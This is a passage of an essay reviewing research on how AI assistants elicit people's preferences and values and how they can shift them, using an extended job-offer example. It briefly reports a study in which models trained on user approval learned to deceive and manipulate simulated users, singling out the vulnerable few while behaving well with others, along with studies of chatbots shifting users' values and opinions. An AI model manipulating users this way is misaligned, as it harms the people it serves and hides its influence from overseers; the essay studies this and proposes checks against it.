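The questions improved GPT-4's predictions in all three areas, compared with knowing nothing about the person, although for email addresses only the invented examples made a statistically significant difference. For articles, open-ended questions worked significantly better than labelled examples. GPT-4's questions did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. People generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often found it less demanding.

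Some written descriptions did not match the writer's own judgements. One person wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". People who described their taste in articles rated how well they had covered the subject at 5.3 out of 7 on average before seeing the test cases, and 3.9 after. They may have formed new preferences when they saw the cases, or already had them and forgotten to mention them.

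#### Did the questions change the answers?

Prediction accuracy cannot distinguish a preference the person recognised from one the model suggested. If a question persuaded someone that stealing from a large company is acceptable, and they said so again in the test a few minutes later, GPT-4's predictions would still score well. People could also look back at their conversation during the test. Li and colleagues told them to ignore it if it conflicted with their intuition but could not check whether they did.

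They checked for one kind of influence by comparing, for each test case, the share of people who said yes after GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a description. The shares were similar, so they concluded that the questions had not shifted people's preferences. This is reasonable evidence against a strong push in one direction, but the shares would stay the same if the questions moved five people from no to yes and another five from yes to no. Each area also had at most 30 people writing descriptions, so a shift of ten percentage points on a single case would be hard to detect. Asking the same people before and after the conversation would be a better test.

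#### Learning to ask better questions

GATE instructed GPT-4 to ask questions, and later researchers have tried training models to ask them. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on generated questions and tested it on a simulated user that answered from a written profile. Training raised a standard measure of word overlap from 0.40 to 0.68. The researchers also counted the questions that the simulated user could not answer from its profile. A question that a real person cannot readily answer may be a poor one, but it may also prompt them to think.

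How well models find unstated preferences also depends on the subject. In the benchmark *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), every model succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care with three preferences to find, but only 20–50% of the time on shopping. Both studies define success as finding information that already exists, so they test models only on the kind of preference the measured view describes.

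### Leading and open questions

Suppose the assistant tells the woman, "It sounds as though being near your family matters more to you than a promotion. Is that right?" She replies, "Yes, I suppose it is." The assistant now has a clear statement of her priorities, but the assistant wrote it. She might have agreed just as easily if it had said she seemed ready for a change.

Suppose the assistant asks instead, "What would an ordinary week be like if you stayed?" She replies, "I'd see Mum on Sunday, and then I'd dread Monday." The assistant had not mentioned her mother or her current job. Her answer also suggests that she may want to leave her job but not her city, a possibility the leading question would have hidden.

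The open question influences her too, because it leads her to think about a typical week instead of the next ten years, and about staying before going. But more of what she says in reply must be her own.

### Letting people correct the model

An assistant will still have to draw conclusions from people's choices, and showing people those conclusions is one way to limit mistakes. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from the problem that any two options differ in many ways. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably does so for the small classes, not because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but nothing in a standard reward model favours one explanation over the other.

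Language models can usually identify sensible explanations when they write them out. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore had one write reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After a participant made a choice, the software displayed its inferences as plain statements about what the person loved, liked or would rather skip. The participant could remove a statement or, in another version, change its strength.

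In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, a model limited to these dimensions predicted new choices better than one limited to randomly chosen dimensions. People's corrections improved the predictions further, and people preferred the profiles the method produced.

The improvement in prediction is better evidence than people's approval of their profiles. Participants who agreed with every statement would have given the model little information beyond what it had already inferred from their choices. The corrections must therefore have contained some information about them, unless agreeing to a statement also influenced what they chose next. But the software wrote the statements, so participants could correct only what the statements covered.

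### Showing people how options can vary

People sometimes know that something is wrong with a draft but cannot say what. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) presents a writing tool for this situation. The tool has a language model write 30 versions of a text and records the model's internal activity for each. A statistical method then finds up to three directions in that activity along which the versions differ most. A second language model compares versions from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name, such as "Formality", which labels a slider that the writer can move.

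Sixteen people revised the same five drafts twice, once with the sliders and once by typing instructions. Half used the sliders first. With the sliders, the median rating for mental demand was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for typing, and the average time per draft fell from 5.7 minutes to 3.2. People thought they had succeeded equally well with both.

Participants said what they intended to change before they saw the sliders. Some sliders named an intention they had already expressed. For example, one person wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they meant. Other sliders offered something participants had not expressed. One person who wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable liked the "Dissonance" slider, but said they had not been able to think of how to describe that quality. All 16 participants agreed that the sliders covered things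 they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes.

Mallavarapu and Gu see this as people recognising preferences that they could not have recalled. But people find most plausible suggestions useful, so saying "I wanted that" is weak evidence that they wanted it before. In a small follow-up, eight other people judged only the names of possible sliders. They called 81% of DimSteer's names useful, and 84% of an ordinary chatbot's.

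The participants' earlier statements are more informative, because the sliders could not have influenced them. Researchers could also check whether people who had not yet used the sliders asked for the same changes in their typed instructions. As another test, they could include a few sliders for qualities that hardly matter to the draft. If people wanted those just as much, the tool would be creating wishes more often than revealing them.

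The sliders are also limited because they show how the model's versions vary, not what the writer cares about. If an assistant wrote the woman 30 descriptions of life in the other city that all had her flying home at weekends, no slider would prompt her to ask whether her mother might move too. Five participants added a slider of their own. When asked which tool they would use for their own writing, eight participants chose the sliders and eight chose typing.

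#### Interfaces that ask

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies software that builds a small interface on request, such as an event planner or a study guide. The software makes many decisions that the user never asked for, and people rarely question them once the result looks finished. When the researchers showed ten people finished interfaces and asked what they would change, the participants suggested 332 changes in total. Some of these were probably real wishes that nobody had asked about, but people may also produce an answer because someone has asked, as Converse found with survey questions.

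Kim and colleagues then built a version that points out its own decisions. It may show a rough sketch first, mark a component with a question mark, or offer alternatives to a list. Twelve people each used it for three tasks, in learning, writing and planning. They saw 330 of these prompts and responded to 139. They also rated the origins of 169 of their preferences and said 63% had emerged from seeing the prompt rather than already being on their minds. When they made a choice, they picked one of the displayed options 79% of the time.

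One participant said that without the alternatives, "I would probably have been satisfied and just used it". The alternatives may have helped this person notice a real shortcoming, or may have made them dissatisfied with something that was good enough. The study had no comparison group without prompts. It measured whether people welcomed and used the prompts, but not whether the final interface served them better or whether they still liked their choices later.

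People found the prompts they ignored as welcome as the ones they used, rating both at about 4 out of 5. Some said that seeing an alternative confirmed that they preferred what they already had. These refusals are useful evidence because someone who looks at an attractive suggestion and turns it down is not just going along with the software.

#### Preferences about being asked

Kim and colleagues found little sign that people's choices about the interface carried over from one task to the next, though the study had only six pairs of choices similar enough to compare. People were more consistent in how they liked to be asked. Their receptiveness to prompts in the first two sessions predicted their receptiveness in the third, with a rank correlation of 0.69. By their second or third session, seven of the twelve participants could state a rule, such as wanting prominent questions in interfaces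 with a lot of text.

Another of the study's comparisons is less convincing than it looks. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation in how welcome the prompts were, and differences between tasks for only 4%. But the study had twelve people and only three tasks, and a factor with more groups accounts for more variation by chance. If the 36 ratings were random, people would be expected to account for about 31% of the variation and tasks for about 6%.

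Three participants then used the software for their own tasks over three or four days. Several of their preferences about being asked questions had settled by the second session. All three wanted one profile that they could adjust for particular tasks. Their past behaviour helped predict how they would feel about a prompt, but it was not much better than the group's behaviour at predicting whether they would respond. An assistant could use such a profile to learn that the woman likes several questions at the start and none after that, but it would have to learn separately what she wants to do about the job.

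### Putting values into words

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman use a chatbot to help people express values instead of preferences. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as something a person looks for when choosing that is not just a means to an end. This is narrower than Schwartz's definition. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs it to be open, which is only a practical requirement. If they also want it to be quiet enough for an intimate conversation, that reflects a value.

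The researchers recruited 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT and talked with GPT-4 about what a good reply should take into account. One request came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what the rule was meant to protect, when they had lived by it, or whom they admired for doing so.

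The interview produces a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to pay attention to. The woman's card might list "moments when my mother needs help but won't ask for it". An assistant can learn much more from this than from the word "family", and she can more easily say whether it is right. In the study, 97% of participants arrived at a card.

#### One interview in detail

Klingefjord and colleagues publish a chatbot's interview with a woman who began by saying that abortion is murder. When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she said she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was in college and thinking mainly of herself. The chatbot then asked what she paid attention to now, and she mentioned other people's feelings, her own fear at the time and the consequences of her actions. The questions brought out experiences she had left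 out of her opening statement.

Later questions were more leading. The chatbot asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she replied that it did both, in almost the same words as the chatbot. Her card, "Religious Adherence", then listed "feelings of loyalty and blessing", although she had mentioned neither. These words may have come from someone else's interview, because the software shows a person an existing card when it classifies their new card as expressing the same value.

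She called the card exactly right, but only for Christians, because encouraging people of other religions to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot asked twice more whether the card was acceptable. She first said no, then "Yes but only with fellow Christians". It thanked her for submitting her value and ended the interview without showing her a revised card. A count of approvals would include her, although the card omits her condition and says ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs.

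#### Which value is wiser?

Klingefjord and colleagues then combined the cards into a "moral graph", which records which values people consider wiser in a given context. One value is wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else. In the homework case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, since both aim at a sense of achievement. They did not rank curiosity above or below a healthy family environment, because these are separate goods.

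People find it hard to compare values in the abstract, so GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Participants read three stories and said whether each person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the graph gained a link from the old value to the new one. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links, with only one small cycle.

The researchers found the leading values using PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for beating one that has beaten others. On the abortion question, the value that women with experience of the decision expressed most often rose towards the top as more people took part, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This suggests the graph can identify relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts beforehand, though it is a single example.

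About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had been placed fairly after seeing one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise. Participants gave these answers at the end of a session that typically took 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues did not check whether people still endorsed their cards later or acted on them.

The stories are a more serious weakness. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who agreed may have been responding to the story rather than judging the values. The near absence of cycles in the graph does not rule this out, because GPT-4 could have produced the same pattern by consistently favouring certain values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much a convincing story can sway people. They could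 test this by giving some participants a story in which the same person changes values in the opposite direction. If a majority also called that change wise, the link between the two values would reflect the storytelling.

The graph is meant to guide a model that serves many people. It would be a poor way to decide what the woman should do, since a majority might think it wiser to put family first in a case like hers without knowing anything about her mother or her job.

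### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) build on this work, using the moral graph as a case study. They argue that AI systems and institutions need "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value and record the reasons behind it. They contrast these with preference orderings and with plain text, such as an instruction to be helpful. If someone puts career before relationships, a preference ordering is the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from other people. Plain text can express anything, including a political slogan, and does not specify how one sentence relates to another.

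They describe several kinds of restriction. A model might accept as values only things that people consider part of living well, and leave out means to other ends, such as acquiring wealth. It might require that a value be connected to real situations or practices, or check that it remains useful from many points of view. It might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an oversight. Someone who tells an assistant that they want to live healthily may care about energy and enjoyment rather than test results or a longer life, and a thick model should record which of these they care about.

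Edelman and colleagues do not test whether such models work better, and they describe the approach as still mostly theoretical. The restrictions could also exclude things that matter. If the woman grew up poor, she may value having savings more than what she could buy with them. An assistant that treated money only as a means would then discard one of her strongest reasons for taking the job, so she would need to be able to overrule it.

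A value can also meet all these conditions and still have come from the AI. Edelman and colleagues write that when people accept a model's suggestions in a long conversation, it becomes hard to tell those suggestions from preferences people would have reported on their own. They make this criticism of plain text, but the "Religious Adherence" card has much the same problem, even though it has the structure they recommend. They list the difference between real moral assistance and subtle manipulation as an open question.

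The assistant could partly fix this by recording where each item came from as well as the reason for it. The woman's card could note that she mentioned Sundays with her mother herself, and that the assistant suggested "independence" and she agreed. A month later, before showing her the card, the assistant could ask what matters to her in the decision. If she no longer mentions independence, the assistant should give it less weight. If she does mention it, she may have made the idea her own or may only have remembered the suggestion. The assistant could better judge which if it had also asked her what mattered before their first conversation.

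## Checking whether the AI has changed what the person values

An assistant can ask the woman with the job offer what matters to her before their first conversation, then check later whether her answers have changed. This matters because an assistant can satisfy her preferences by changing them. If developers judge the assistant by how well it predicts her answers, or by how satisfied she says she is, its score will rise if it learns what she wants, but also if it leads her to want something easier to predict or provide.

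Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how often real people would reward this strategy.

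*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for several risks, including users handing their value judgements over to the AI. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. The study mostly measured the potential for harm, and some of these users may have welcomed firm advice that they would still endorse a year later. Even so, a developer can't rely on approval ratings to reveal unwanted influence.

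### A neutral conversation that shifted people's values

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without trying to. In a single session, 200 American adults went through three phases. In each phase, they read a real dilemma posted online, wrote advice, and answered a different third of the PVQ-RR, the questionnaire on Schwartz's values. One dilemma, much like the woman's, was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner who likes their current city. The other two involved a teenager whose stepfather wants him to study law and a young man who wants to move out although his family depends on him.

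Only the second phase involved AI. Fifty people each talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini until they had sent five messages or ten minutes had passed. The instructions, which did not name any values, told the chatbot to be a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action, promote any value or settle the dilemma. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

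The main measure was personal focus, which is a person's average rating for items about independence, novelty, enjoyment, success and power, minus their average for items about security, tradition, conformity and concern for others. Someone who averages 4.0 on the first set and 4.4 on the second scores −0.4. Rahman and colleagues compared each chat group's change in score with the control group's. If a chat group's average score rose by 0.5 and the control group's by 0.1, the estimated effect of the chat would be 0.4.

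All four groups started slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. Immediately after the second phase, the estimated effects were:

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards personal focus, in scale points | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Shift in standard deviations (*d*) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

A shift of this size would move someone from the middle of the original group to between the 64th and 70th percentile. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for success and power. Participants rated concern for others nearly as highly as before.

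By the end of the third phase, after one more dilemma without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About two thirds of this narrowing came from personal focus falling again in the chat groups, and the rest came from its continued slow rise in the control group. With 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small lasting effect.

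Another difference appeared only in the third phase, when the averages had almost returned to the control group's level. People who had chatted varied less than the control group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though not in which values they favoured.

#### What caused the shift?

Three models from different companies moved people in the same direction. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, and earlier tests of model outputs support this. But the chat groups also spent about four minutes longer on the second phase than the control group. Thinking about a dilemma for longer might itself make personal ambitions seem more important, with or without an AI. A control group that spent the same amount of time writing alone, or talking with another person, would help separate these explanations.

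Participants rated the chatbot on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trust, but none of these ratings reliably predicted the change in their values.

### Reading values from the transcript afterwards

These results suggest that inferring someone's values from conversations with an AI can be misleading. If the assistant updates the woman's profile after they discuss the job offer, the profile may record how much success matters to her at that moment rather than in general. Her priorities might return to normal by that evening, but the profile would stay the same. If the assistant then used it to choose what to emphasise, a temporary shift could influence many later conversations.

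Separating her messages from the assistant's would not fully solve this. In the experiment, participants wrote their own advice in an editor that blocked pasting. Their advice still shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with messages from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The overlap in content words was 5–7 percentage points higher. Participants rarely copied whole phrases, so software that searches for copied text would miss most of this influence.

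A brief shift also matters if she has to decide while it lasts, for example because the employer wants an answer tonight. Rahman and colleagues did not measure this effect on decisions, because they did not score which action each participant recommended. Participants also considered strangers' dilemmas, and people may be harder or easier to influence about their own.

### Assistants with a deliberate slant

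In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

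Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those it agreed with said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. People took the survey in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the shift lasted.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) found similar shifts in two further experiments with 2,582 people. Telling people about the bias before or after the task did not reduce its effect, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

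The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various actions were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and had neutral, non-moral conversations with another chatbot about four others. If the first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. Forty-seven people rated the cases again about two weeks later:

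| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.5 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

These averages cover the 26 people who had all three kinds of cases. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues conclude that people were unaware of the persuasion, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a position and still like it.

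Part of the pattern in the table may also be due to chance. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, because some were extreme by chance, and the chatbot always argued in that direction. This shift would not show up in the average for the neutral cases, which combined high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this explanation out. A more direct test would have the chatbot sometimes push people further towards the extremes.

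This effect lasted for two weeks, while the one in Rahman and colleagues' study faded within a session. Two differences between the studies may explain this. Unlike Rahman's thinking partners, Teng's chatbot argued for a position. Teng also asked about the same cases each time, so participants may have remembered their new ratings and repeated them, whereas Rahman used a new dilemma and new questions in each phase. Someone could well keep a new opinion about one manager while their general priorities return to where they were.

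### Whose tastes should the assistant serve?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically as a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, a system acts and receives a reward according to one fixed rule. In a DR-MDP, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change that state of mind as well as the world.

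Suppose the assistant plans the woman's weekends for two months. It can follow her present tastes and arrange visits to her family, which she rates at 5 each month. Or it can spend the first month steering her towards professional events, which she rates at 3. By the second month she has come to love these events and rates them at 10, but by her original tastes that month would be worth 1.

| | First month | Second month | Total |
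|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her present tastes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Change them, scored by her tastes at the time | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Change them, scored by her original tastes | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An assistant that maximises real-time reward, the total by her tastes at the time, will change her tastes, because that scores 13 rather than 10. One that maximises initial reward, the total by her original tastes, will serve her as she is, because that scores 10 rather than 4. But it would also keep planning family visits if she came on her own to prefer professional events, and it would score higher by steering her back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

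The incentive to change her grows with time. Over *n* months, changing her earns 3 + 10(*n* − 1) and serving her earns 5*n*. Even if she rated the first month at −40, changing her would earn more from the eleventh month onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for situations with two possible sets of tastes, where the change can't be reversed. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward over a long enough period will make the change.

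#### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue. To apply them all to this example, suppose that her tastes would not change without the assistant, and that she would rate the first month of persuasion at 6 according to her new tastes.

| Objective | Whose tastes count | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has each month | Changes her (13 against 10) |
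| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Changes her (16 against 10) |
| Initial reward | Those she started with | Serves her (10 against 4) |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the assistant | Serves her (10 against 4) |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has each month, but the assistant may not alter how they develop | Serves her |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, ignoring later months | Serves her (5 against 3) |
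| Privileged reward | Those the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All the tastes she could have, each of which must rate the assistant at least as highly as doing nothing | May do nothing |

Several objectives that do well in this case fail in others. A myopic system will offer clickbait, which pleases people at first but later makes them distrust its recommendations. A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can even change their tastes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one, and he then hates the life.

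ParetoUD is the most cautious objective in the table. Suppose that without the assistant, she would plan weekends worth 4 a month by her original tastes and 3 by her new ones. Family visits would be worth only 2 a month by her new tastes. Over two months, serving her scores 10 by her original tastes, compared with 8 for doing nothing, but only 4 by her new ones, compared with 6. Changing her scores 4 by her original tastes, compared with 8 for doing nothing. Since both options are worse than doing nothing by at least one set of tastes, only doing nothing is acceptable under ParetoUD.

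Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They compare recommender systems to real-time reward, because these systems learn from what users click on at the time. They compare standard RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge replies after reading them, by which point the replies may have flattered or misled them. This comparison is loose, since an annotator usually judges a single exchange rather than months of conversation. Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF as an example of myopic reward.

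The model assumes the system knows every set of tastes a person could have and what would cause each one. Real systems know much less, but knowing more would not settle which tastes should count. The same numbers could describe a lonely man whose assistant persuades him to join a choir. He dislikes the first month and loves the second, and most people would probably approve of that change.

### Conditions on acceptable change

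If no single objective is satisfactory, a developer could still choose one and limit how the assistant may change people while pursuing it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose five such limits. They start from the view that preferences are constructed, and argue that influencing them is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

- **Inner coherence:** the assistant should not set a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values against one another. If the woman wants a higher salary to support her family, it should notice when the extra hours would keep her away from them.
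- **Reflective endorsement:** she should still approve of what happened when she looks back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** the assistant should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate, for example about rents in the other city.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should help her keep her options open, perhaps by asking the employer for more time.

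Bounded influence has the most direct mathematical form. Let *D*<sub>t</sub> be the distance at time *t* between the person's expected preferences with the assistant and her expected preferences under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran require each *D*<sub>t</sub> to stay below one limit and the sum over all times to stay below another.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits for others to choose, and these choices largely determine the result. Suppose that talking with a chatbot raises personal focus by 0.4 points compared with reading a text, and that talking with a friend raises it by 0.3. The chatbot's influence is then 0.4 points if the baseline is reading and 0.1 if it is talking with a friend. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education. They also note that no intervention would be the wrong baseline for someone with an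 addiction, because any large improvement would then count as excessive influence.

The formula can also miss strong influence because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. If an assistant were equally likely to push the woman strongly towards her family or strongly towards her career, its expected influence could be zero. A better measure would compare the whole range of possible outcomes.

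Reflective endorsement has the same problem as final reward, because the assistant may have already changed the person who looks back. In the weekend example, the woman would approve of her new life at the end of the second month. Bounded influence could still rule out the change, but only if someone had set the limit low enough.

### Four practical checks

A developer can look for unwanted influence without settling all these questions. Four checks cover different parts of the problem.

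The assistant's developer should get a baseline by asking people about their values and preferences before they talk with it, because asking them afterwards what they used to think is unreliable. Jakesch and colleagues asked afterwards, to avoid committing people to an opinion before they wrote, and found that the slanted assistants had also shifted what people reported having thought before. A baseline should include open questions as well as ratings.

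Being asked about values can change people's answers, so the developer needs a comparison group that answers the same questions without using the assistant. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide on changes to American defence spending after talking with either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the issue in terms of particular values. The framed chatbots changed people's budgets compared with the neutral one, but some people whose values clashed with the frame became more committed to their original preference. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average, and large shifts in a few people barely change it. If 2% of users shift by three points and nobody else shifts, the average changes by only 0.06 points. So the developer should also look at how far each person moved.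 Rahman and colleagues' results suggest that even a neutral chatbot may have an effect, so the developer should include a group that uses no chatbot.

The developer should ask again after several weeks, using different questions about the same values so that people can't repeat a remembered answer. Rahman and colleagues first tested their three sets of questions on another 100 people to check that the sets gave similar scores. If a shift in the person's values fades, the assistant should not store it as lasting. If it lasts, the person may have learned something or been persuaded, and the second set of answers doesn't show which.

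**Endorsement after disclosure.** The assistant can show the woman what she said before they talked, what she says now and which considerations it raised in between, then ask which answer she stands by. It should quote her exactly instead of summarizing, because people often fail to notice a mistake in the record of their own choices. Her approval is still limited evidence, because in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, telling people about an assistant's bias did not undo its effect. It would help to ask her beforehand what kinds of influence she would welcome. She might want the assistant to correct her facts and point out options she has missed, but not to argue about how much her family should matter. She and the assistant could then check the conversation against what she said she wanted.

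The comparison group is useful only for testing an assistant on many people, because nobody can observe the same woman with and without the assistant. She can use the other three checks herself. For example, she could write down her reasons tonight, talk with the assistant tomorrow, and read both sets of reasons next week before she replies to the employer.

### The objection that all advice influences people

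A critic could fairly say that these checks hold AI to a standard that no human adviser meets. Friends, parents and teachers also change what people value, and few of them record what those people valued beforehand. An assistant that never influenced anyone would also be useless to the woman, who is asking for help because she has not made up her mind.

The constructed view strengthens this objection. Sharma and colleagues define a distorted value judgement as one that is not authentic to the person's values, and say that each person must discover their values for themselves. But if the woman had no settled preference before the conversation, the assistant could not have replaced one. We can only compare her preference with those she would have formed with a friend, with a different assistant or alone, and none of these is her true preference.

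Influence alone is therefore not enough to condemn an assistant, but it is still worth measuring. The woman's friends have different opinions about careers, so if she asks several of them, their biases may partly cancel out. Millions of people may ask the same few models, and the three that Rahman and colleagues tested all shifted people in the same direction. A small shift that would hardly matter from one friend could then affect a whole population. Developers may also train an assistant on the approval of the people it has influenced, which rewards whatever influence pleases them. Friends want approval too, but they have far fewer conversations from which to learn how to get it.

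How an assistant influences a person matters as well as how much. If it tells a woman considering a new job that the job requires work every weekend, and she decides to stay where she is, her preference has changed for a reason she can check and explain. If it mentions her career five times and her mother once, she may change her mind just as much without knowing why. A questionnaire could record the same shift in both cases, so someone also has to read the conversation. Even then, readers might disagree about whether five mentions were too many, since she may have been neglecting her career for years.
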